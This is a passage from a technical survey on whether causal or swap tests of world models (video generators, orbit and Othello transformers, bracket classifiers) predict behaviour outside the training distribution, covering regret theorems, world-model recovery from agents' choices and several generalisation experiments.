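*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proves a matching result for robots that handle objects. In its example, the noise U comes from a normal distribution. The outcome in the first model is U under both actions, while in the second it is U under one action and −U under the other. The two models make the same predictions for each action and give the same average effect of switching actions, but the effect in a given case is zero in the first model and −2U in the second.

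They point out that a cautious planner might want to reject any change of plan that is likely to make things worse in the same physical situation. Predictions for each plan don't determine how likely that is. For the delivery robot, the probability could be anything from 0% to 50%.

Their proposed system infers hidden properties such as mass and friction from what happened, then reuses them when it predicts the result of another action. During training, it also predicts the other action's outcome, infers the hidden circumstances from that prediction, and tries to recover the original outcome. This check can't distinguish the flood world from the barrier world. In the barrier world, success on the left implies failure on the right, which in turn implies success on the left, so the system recovers the original outcome perfectly. Lin and colleagues' test, in which a language model changes a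 premise and changes it back, has the same weakness. The correct pairing must therefore come from the system's assumptions about which objects an action affects. The paper proposing the system describes experiments to test it but reports no results.

### Consequences for swap tests

Most swap tests, including What-If World, measure responses to interventions. A model could pass every such test and still be wrong about what would have happened on a particular drive.

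A fair counterfactual test has to give the model either the mechanism or paired runs to learn from. In their abduction tasks, Vashishtha and colleagues show the language model the program itself. CoPhy provides paired runs for training, which ordinary footage does not. Without either, even a perfect predictor may choose the wrong answer, so a low score is weak evidence of how well it has learned the effects of actions.

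### An agent that copes with every intervention

The results about competence are based on an agent's choices instead of its predictions. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) measure competence by regret, the gap between an agent's average payoff and the best average payoff possible under the same conditions. A regret bound of 0.1 means the gap never exceeds 0.1.

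Their theorem concerns an agent that makes one decision in an environment of causally connected variables. It has these conditions:

- The agent meets the regret bound after every local intervention, meaning any change to a variable that doesn't depend on the others, and after every random mixture of such interventions.
- The agent knows which intervention or mixture applies.
- Its decision doesn't affect the variables that help determine its payoff, as when someone classifies an image or bets on a result.
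- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.

Under these conditions, in almost all environments, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the payoff. The model is exact when regret is zero, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret. The exceptional environments are finely balanced, such as those where a variable changes how much the payoff varies but not its average.

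The proof finds the point at which the agent's choice switches. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp is on, and wins 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A tester wants to learn p, the chance that the lamp lights when somebody turns on its switch. The tester tells the agent that somebody will turn on the switch with probability q and will otherwise force the lamp off. A bet on "on" then wins with probability qp, and a bet on "off" wins with probability 1 − qp. The two are equally good when

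q = 1/(2p)

If an agent with no regret changes its bet at q = 0.625, p must be 0.8. The tester can then repeat the procedure with the switch off, this time mixing in cases where somebody forces the lamp on. If that gives a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.8, the lamp depends on the switch. The theorem assumes that the causal graph has no cycles, so the arrow must point from the switch to the lamp. The tester learns this from the agent's bets alone, without asking it about causes.

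An agent with a regret bound of 0.1 could switch its bet anywhere from q = 0.56 to q = 0.69, so a tester who took the switching point as exact would get an estimate of p between 0.73 and 0.89. With a bound of 0.01, the estimate would be within about 0.01 of the true value.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret. Together, these results limit what training can achieve. If the training data show only how often the switch and the lamp are on together, they are usually compatible with either direction of causation. Without further assumptions, no training method could then guarantee an agent that copes with every intervention.

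This is consistent with the result about the two paths. The theorem recovers a model of what happens after interventions, and such a model needn't specify how the outcome of one action in a particular case relates to the outcome another action would have had. An agent could meet all the conditions and still not know whether the robot that got through on the left would have got through on the right. It would know only if its model included the hidden circumstances as variables.

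### Reading a model from an agent's choice of goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that pursue many goals in one environment. The paper contrasts its result with Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal representation because the world is its own best model.

The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see the current one, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states never change. A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of steps in the longest one. The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

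Suppose a sticky door opens on 30% of pushes, and an observer wants to learn this from a robot's behaviour. The observer gives the robot an either-or goal. It can press a green button and then have the door open on at most r of its next ten pushes, or press a red button and have it open on more than r. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it should choose the likelier option:

| r | At most r openings | More than r openings | Better first move |
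|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Red |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Red |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Green |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Green |

If the robot always chooses the better option, its switch to green at r = 3 shows that the door opens on about 26% to 36% of pushes. With 100 pushes, the range would be about one percentage point wide. A robot with a failure rate of 50% could choose either button at r = 2 and r = 3, but it would still have to press red at r = 1 and green at r = 4.

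The same procedure works for every transition. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error of the recovered value is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, a goal depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10%, the limit on the error is about 0.07. Longer goals and fewer failures both lower this limit. Rare transitions are harder to recover. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, the limit is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing useful about that transition.

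The theorem doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate results. Such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely. Richens and colleagues prove that its behaviour can be optimal without revealing anything about the transition probabilities. This fits Vafa and colleagues' finding that a model's ability to choose legal next moves almost every time is weak evidence that it has a coherent map.

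In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The procedure still recovered the transitions fairly accurately, and the average error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Good average performance may therefore be enough for the procedure to work, at least in small environments.

Two of the assumptions are that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both, but requires a failure rate below 50% for agents that act at random. This limit is needed because a robot in the door example could toss a coin to choose its button, do everything else correctly, and succeed half the time whatever r is. Its failure rate would never be above 50%, but its choice of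 button would give no information about the door.

Cifuentes also reduces the number of goals an agent must handle. The goal with ten pushes covers 1,024 possible sequences of openings and failures, but the new proof needs only goals that combine two sequences.

### What it means to contain a model

Both theorems show that somebody could work out a model from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses one. A table listing the best action for every goal and history would satisfy the 2025 theorem without calculating anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their result concerns what the policy encodes, not how the agent plans.

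Editing experiments like those on Othello-GPT address that further question. Richens and colleagues warn that such experiments risk circular reasoning, because an agent that responds consistently to edits must already have something like a causal model. This criticism seems too harsh for the Othello work, since Li, Hopkins and colleagues measured whether the network responded correctly to a flipped disc rather than assuming it would.

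The two theorems also concern different kinds of knowledge. An agent that can pursue many goals must know what its own actions lead to, but if two parts of the environment always change at the same moment, it may not need to know which one causes the other. An agent that copes with interventions on either part does need to know this. Competence at many goals is therefore weaker evidence of how an agent would handle a mass swap, in which somebody else changes the scene, than of how it would handle a swap of its own actions.

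### Why passing a set of swaps isn't enough

Both theorems start from a guarantee about every case in a large set, rather than from test results, which can cover only some of those cases.

Suppose a tester tries the lamp bet only at q = 0.5 and q = 0.75, and the agent correctly bets on "off" and then "on". The true value of p is 0.8, but an agent that put it at 0.7 or 0.95 would also pass, as would a table with two entries. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent which copes with fewer interventions has still learned part of the causal model, but their theorem doesn't establish which part.

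Choosing the swaps at random lets the tester put a bound on the failure rate. If a system passes all 200 swaps in a random sample, the tester can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about 1.5% of swaps drawn in the same way. But those failures might all involve the same cause, such as friction, and the system's regret could then be large whenever friction changes. The bound also doesn't cover kinds of swap that the tester never included.

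The theorems imply even less about systems that fail many swaps. Richens and Everitt's result covers prediction and some generative tasks, so it could in principle apply to a video model. But even the best model in What-If World got most outcomes wrong, so it is far from meeting a tight regret bound. Such failures don't prove that a model of the environment is missing, either. As Richens and colleagues point out, an agent may know how its environment works and still plan badly. The AutumnBench program, for example, had the true rules and still planned badly.

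## Experiments on whether causal tests predict behaviour outside the training distribution

People usually want to know what a system will do in conditions that neither its training nor its tests covered. The regret theorem doesn't settle this, and few studies of swap tests have examined it. Cai and colleagues, for instance, did not test whether models that score high on What-If World also perform well in deployment. The best evidence so far comes from small models trained on artificial data, where researchers know exactly what the training covered.

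### Three kinds of shift

"Out-of-distribution" can mean that values lie outside the training range, that familiar parts appear in new combinations, or that the rules have changed. Suppose in every training video of the two-ball collision, the striking ball has a speed between 1 and 2, the heavy ball is red, the light ball is blue, and the contact is elastic.

| Kind of shift | Example | Test that bears on it |
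|---|---|---|
| New values | The striking ball moves at speed 4 | A mass swap at speeds outside the training range |
| New combinations | The light ball is red | A colour swap |
| New rules | The balls stick together | A test that alters a law, such as CF-World or sums in base 9 |

A model can pass a test for one kind of shift and fail on another. For example, a model might treat any ball faster than those in its training data as if it moved at the highest training speed, here 2. If a ball of mass 3 moving at speed 4 hits a stationary ball of mass 1 in an elastic collision, the balls should leave at velocities of 2 and 6, or −2 and 2 if the masses are swapped. This model shows 1 and 3, or −1 and 1 after the swap. It passes a test that checks only directions, because the striking ball still bounces back after the swap, but every speed is half what it should be.

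Of the tests described earlier, "The onion chopped the chef" combines familiar words in a new way, while EvoBelief's grid world introduces a new rule when the key stops working. Outsiders often can't tell which kind of shift, if any, a test of a commercial video model involves, because they don't know what was in the training data.

### Video models trained only on moving balls

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, avoided that problem by training video diffusion models from scratch on simulated two-dimensional scenes. In each scene, a ball moved at constant speed, two balls collided elastically, or a thrown ball fell. The models received the first three frames and generated the rest, and software measured the balls' speeds. All balls had the same density, so a heavier ball was visibly larger.

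On the constant-speed task, the model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012 for values within the training range. That is close to the 0.010 error that the software produces on the simulator's own videos. For values outside the training range, the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More training data didn't reliably reduce this error. For a medium-sized model, it was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

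This is a bad result because the task needs no hidden information. The first three frames show how fast the ball is moving, and the model only has to keep it moving at that speed.

The models didn't always fail on cases missing from the training data, though. Kang and colleagues trained models on slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0), then tested them on speeds in between. The generated balls sped up or slowed down towards one of the two training ranges for no physical reason. When the gap was narrower, the models mostly got the missing speeds right. In collisions, leaving out a block of speed combinations also did little harm if training examples surrounded it, but errors were large for values outside the training range.

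The models did much better on new combinations when their training was varied enough. Each scene in this experiment contained a red ball and four objects chosen from eight types, such as jars, bars and standing sticks, giving 70 possible combinations. People judged whether each generated video looked physically wrong.

| Combinations in training | Wrong on familiar combinations | Wrong on new combinations |
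|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The number of training videos grew along with the number of combinations, from 600,000 to 6 million, so the experiment doesn't fully separate variety from quantity. Variety seems the more likely cause, since the results on familiar combinations hardly changed. Model size also mattered, as a smaller model trained on all 60 combinations got 24% of the new ones wrong.

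The first two rows of the table also show that accuracy on familiar scenes can be a poor guide to accuracy on new ones. Both models failed on 3% of familiar scenes, but one failed almost four times as often as the other on new scenes.

### Colour first, shape last

Kang and colleagues think the models imitate the most similar training case instead of applying a general rule. To find out what counts as similar, they trained a model on videos of red balls and blue squares, then gave it opening frames showing a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 tests, the model kept the object's colour but changed its shape to match the training videos, so blue balls became squares and red squares became balls immediately after the opening frames.

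Comparing other pairs of properties in the same way gave the order colour, size, velocity, shape. When two conflicted, the model kept the earlier one and altered the later one. The order may depend on the values tested. The speeds were 1 and 4 and the sizes were 0.7 and 1.4, and a smaller difference in size might have influenced the model less.

This is a real case of the ambiguity in the example where the heavier ball is red in every clip. The training videos fit the rule that objects keep their shape and the rule that colour determines shape equally well. A colour swap separates the two rules, but it also tests the model on new combinations of colour and shape, so here the swap test and the behaviour it should predict are nearly the same.

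Another experiment supports imitation less clearly. Models trained only on balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0 made slower balls speed up, as expected if they were imitating training examples. When the training data also included mirrored videos, some slow balls reversed direction partway through. But a ball moving right at speed 1 is closer in velocity to one moving right at 2.5 than to one moving left at 2.5, so if the model was copying the nearest training case, nearness must have depended on something other than the difference in velocity.

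These models were small and trained only on simple shapes, so the results may not apply to large models trained on varied footage. *ACWM-Phys* (2026) found a similar gap in a video model that predicts the effects of actions in eight simulated environments. The model did well in familiar conditions and consistently worse in unfamiliar ones, such as a cube pushed to a new part of the workspace or a scene with more cubes than in training. Performance dropped most with deforming materials, particles and robots with many joints.

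*ACWM-Phys* suggests that such models still rely heavily on the statistics of appearance. The drops could also be uneven simply because cloth is harder to predict than a cube, whatever method the model uses. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the gap than for this explanation of it.

One possible remedy is to have a model write the rule down as code. *MPMWorlds* (2026) compares video diffusion with models that write simulation code for scenes of interacting materials. The code stayed stable over long predictions, but the models that wrote it estimated shapes from the images poorly. A simple mechanism for choosing between the two approaches combined some of their strengths. The comparison may favour code, since simulation code also produced every video in the benchmark.

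### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model might also have learned a rule that shows up only when it has to learn something new. Kepler could predict where planets would be, but Newton's laws also explained the forces on them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun, to test whether it had learned about the forces as well as the orbits. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet doesn't move.

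The researchers then fine-tuned the model to output the gravitational force on a planet, giving it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. A simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same number of examples.

In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions of the force's strength. Newton's law is

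F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of the model's predictions gave five different formulas, none of them correct. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which contains no distance at all, so moving the planet further from its sun would leave the force unchanged. The simple method's predictions gave Newton's law all five times.

That comparison is somewhat unfair because the simple method received the masses, while the transformer saw only positions, and a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Two other results answer most of this objection. In the first force test, the researchers rescaled the forces on each orbit so that the largest was 1, which left only distance and direction to learn. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion reveals the masses, and it failed too.

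Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model applies a different law to each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for that claim, since a search for a formula that fits poor predictions could return a different one each time. The experiment does show that predicting orbits almost perfectly didn't help the model learn forces the way knowing Newton's law would have.

### A test of what a model learns from few examples

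This experiment uses a general method for measuring inductive bias, which is a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when many fit the examples. Vafa and colleagues call the method an "inductive bias probe", but "inductive bias test" avoids confusion with probes that read a model's activations.

The Othello test labels each board position 0 or 1 at random, fine-tunes a network on 100 labelled games, and checks the labels it gives to other games. It repeats this with 100 sets of labels. If the network learns in terms of the board, it should give the same label to two games that reach the same board by different moves. The score R measures this invariance. The network should also often give different labels to games that reach different boards, and the score D measures this sensitivity.

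After training on Othello, the transformer did slightly worse than an untrained copy on R (0.703 against 0.708) and much worse on D (0.624 against 0.843). But when both had to learn new tasks about the board, such as which colour has more discs, the Othello-trained transformer reached 95.6% and the other 75.4%. Training on Othello had clearly taught it something useful about boards that the test did not detect.

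The paper nevertheless reports that the test predicts this kind of transfer. It combines the scores into the ratio R/(1 − D), which rises as either score improves, and gives unsigned correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 on three tasks. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores of all ten networks (five architectures, each trained and untrained) gives values of almost exactly the same size, but negative, meaning that networks with higher ratios did worse on the new tasks.

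An untrained recurrent network largely accounts for the negative correlation. Its D is 0.990, so the formula divides by 0.010 and produces a ratio of 22.8, while no other network's ratio exceeds 4.6. But the correlation is also negative, at −0.60 to −0.67, among the five trained networks alone. Five networks are too few to establish that the test is inversely related to transfer, but these results don't support using it to forecast transfer.

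The trained networks were more likely to give two different boards the same label if the same moves were legal on both. This fits the training task, which was only to predict the next move. It also doesn't contradict the editing experiments on Othello-GPT, because a network can compute legal moves from a stored board and still not rely on that board when it learns a new task from 100 examples.

### Forecasts from attention heads

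Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked directly whether evidence from inside a model can forecast what it will do on unfamiliar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data:

- Equal count: the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- Nesting: every closing bracket also has an earlier opening bracket to match.

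The training data contained only strings on which the two rules agree, such as "(())", which satisfies both, and "())", which satisfies neither. The final test used unfamiliar strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting. The shortest such string is ")(", which is "()" with its brackets swapped, so this test works much like an asymmetry test.

All 270 models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. On the unfamiliar strings, 66 models accepted every string, as the equal-count rule requires, while 28 rejected at least 90%, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18 classified unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone, which would have greatly lowered their accuracy on familiar strings.

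Li and colleagues tried to predict which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar strings by examining its attention heads as it read familiar ones. In some models, a head's attention distinguished positions where too many brackets had already closed from the rest. Among models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar strings. However, about a third of the models that mostly followed the rule had no such head.

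They also tested forecasts on models that hadn't been used to fit them. The score is the chance that a forecast ranks a random nesting model above a random model of another kind, so 0.5 is guessing:

| Basis of the forecast | Familiar training settings | New training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Nesting-related head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers and heads, and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

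Someone who knew a model's training settings, such as weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, and had seen other models trained the same way could predict its rule without examining its internals. The internal evidence helped only when the settings were new. This comparison covers only six combinations of settings, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Li and colleagues disabled the attention patterns by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with one type of nesting-related head then followed the nesting rule less often, but models with the other type followed it more often, even though both types had predicted that a model would follow the rule. A feature can therefore predict a behaviour while making it less likely.

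In the same experiment, disabling the patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. An editing test that uses only ordinary inputs may therefore miss that an edit removes something that matters on other inputs.

The forecasts extended beyond brackets to 79 models that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model with the right rule moves "does" to the front, and one with the simpler rule moves "doesn't". A head that attends to the main verb's auxiliary predicted which rule a model would apply to unfamiliar sentences, with a score of 0.76, but disabling these heads changed almost nothing.

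### Checking whether a model still uses its usual mechanism

A user of a single language model instead needs to know when to trust an answer. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, use activation swaps for this. In one of their five tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier work had located activations that hold the results of comparing the price with each limit. The shifted version of the task changes details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign.

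Their best method works as follows:

1. Run the model on the new question and record both its answer and the activations that should hold the comparisons.
2. Copy those activations into runs on several familiar questions that the model answered correctly.
3. Check how strongly these runs now produce the answer to the new question.

If they do, the answer depends on the usual mechanism and is probably right. If they don't, the model may have reached it some other way.

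On familiar inputs, methods of this kind did about as well as the model's own confidence, or slightly better. On shifted inputs they did significantly better than the existing methods, and the swap method improved the average score by 13.84%. The score is the same type as in the bracket study, except that it measures how well a method ranks right answers above wrong ones.

This result need not conflict with the bracket study, where a head that suppressed a rule still helped to forecast it, because the two studies predict different things. Li and colleagues predict which rule a whole model will follow, and any reliable trace of its training can help with that. Whether one answer is right, which is what Huang and colleagues predict, depends more closely on how the model computed that answer. Their method needs a known mechanism, so nobody could yet apply it to mass in a video generator.

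### Adding a causal graph to a world model

If causal structure helps with unfamiliar cases, building it into a model should improve predictions after interventions. *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that organises a model's internal variables into a causal graph without cycles. The layer was added to eight simple world models, and each was tested on four simulated domains. In each test, a simulator changes one thing, such as a body's position, and computes what happens next. The model passes if it ranks the correct future first among several candidates.

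| Domain | Average without the layer | Average with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Three bodies under gravity | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Chemistry | 25.0% | 28.3% |
| Flat shapes | 45.3% | 48.2% |
| Cubes | 25.8% | 26.9% |

These averages come from the 32 published comparisons. Results improved in 21, got worse in ten and stayed the same in one. The largest gain was in one of the gravity models, from 10.5% to 41%. Ordinary prediction sometimes got worse, and in one chemistry model, accuracy ten steps ahead fell from 78% to 25%.

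The causal graph may account for little of the improvement. Ding and colleagues also changed the training schedule, and in one check they kept the new schedule but bypassed the causal layer. On the gravity task, the original model scored 11.5%, the version that bypassed the layer 27.7% and the full version 31.0%, so about 83% of the gain remained without the layer. The augmented models also trained on the simulator's true state where it was available, which the original models did not.

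The numbers may also be unreliable. What appears to be the same augmented model scores 15% in the main results and 31% in the check, perhaps because the training settings differed. Each comparison also used only one random seed. Ding and colleagues suggest that the layer makes models more robust to distribution shift, but they tested interventions only within the same four domains. A convincing test would give every model the same schedule and information, then add new values, combinations or rules.

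### How to validate a swap test

None of these studies shows that a better swap score correlates with better behaviour outside the training distribution. A study would need about 29 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5 at the usual 5% significance level, and about 85 for a correlation of 0.3. What-If World and CausalCascade each tested nine models. Several versions of one company's model also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models, because they probably share data and design.

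The researchers would have to fix the swaps, the scoring and any thresholds before seeing how the models behave under distribution shift. Otherwise they could try many scores and report the one that happens to fit. They should also validate the score on different models from the ones they used to choose it. The bracket study shows why it is worth holding out every model from certain training settings, rather than models picked at random.

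The swap score must also provide information that ordinary accuracy doesn't. In the experiment with four objects, the models trained on 6 and 30 combinations were equally good on familiar scenes, so a swap score that distinguished them in advance would be useful. Probe scores need the same check, because the Open-Sora probes that Kneifl and colleagues trained did well on the original scenes but transferred poorly.

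A test has to measure the outcome that the claim is about. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, points out that success at continuing passive video is often treated as evidence about interventions, and recommends substituting actions that the model hasn't seen. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that the test cases should be ones on which rival explanations disagree. Its example is a translation system that might track gender directly or might use professions as a stand-in. Both explanations can fit the familiar cases, so only unfamiliar cases can be used to distinguish them.

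Experiments could start with simulated collisions, which would need few resources. Researchers could train a hundred or more small video models, varying their size, random seed and training data, and score each on mass and colour swaps within the training range. They would then measure errors separately for faster balls, new pairings of colour and mass, and less bouncy contact. A model's mass-swap score might predict its errors on the new pairings but not on faster balls, as it would for the imagined model that treats every fast ball alike. For less bouncy contact, the models would need a few frames or examples that reveal the new bounciness, since they could not infer it from the old rule.
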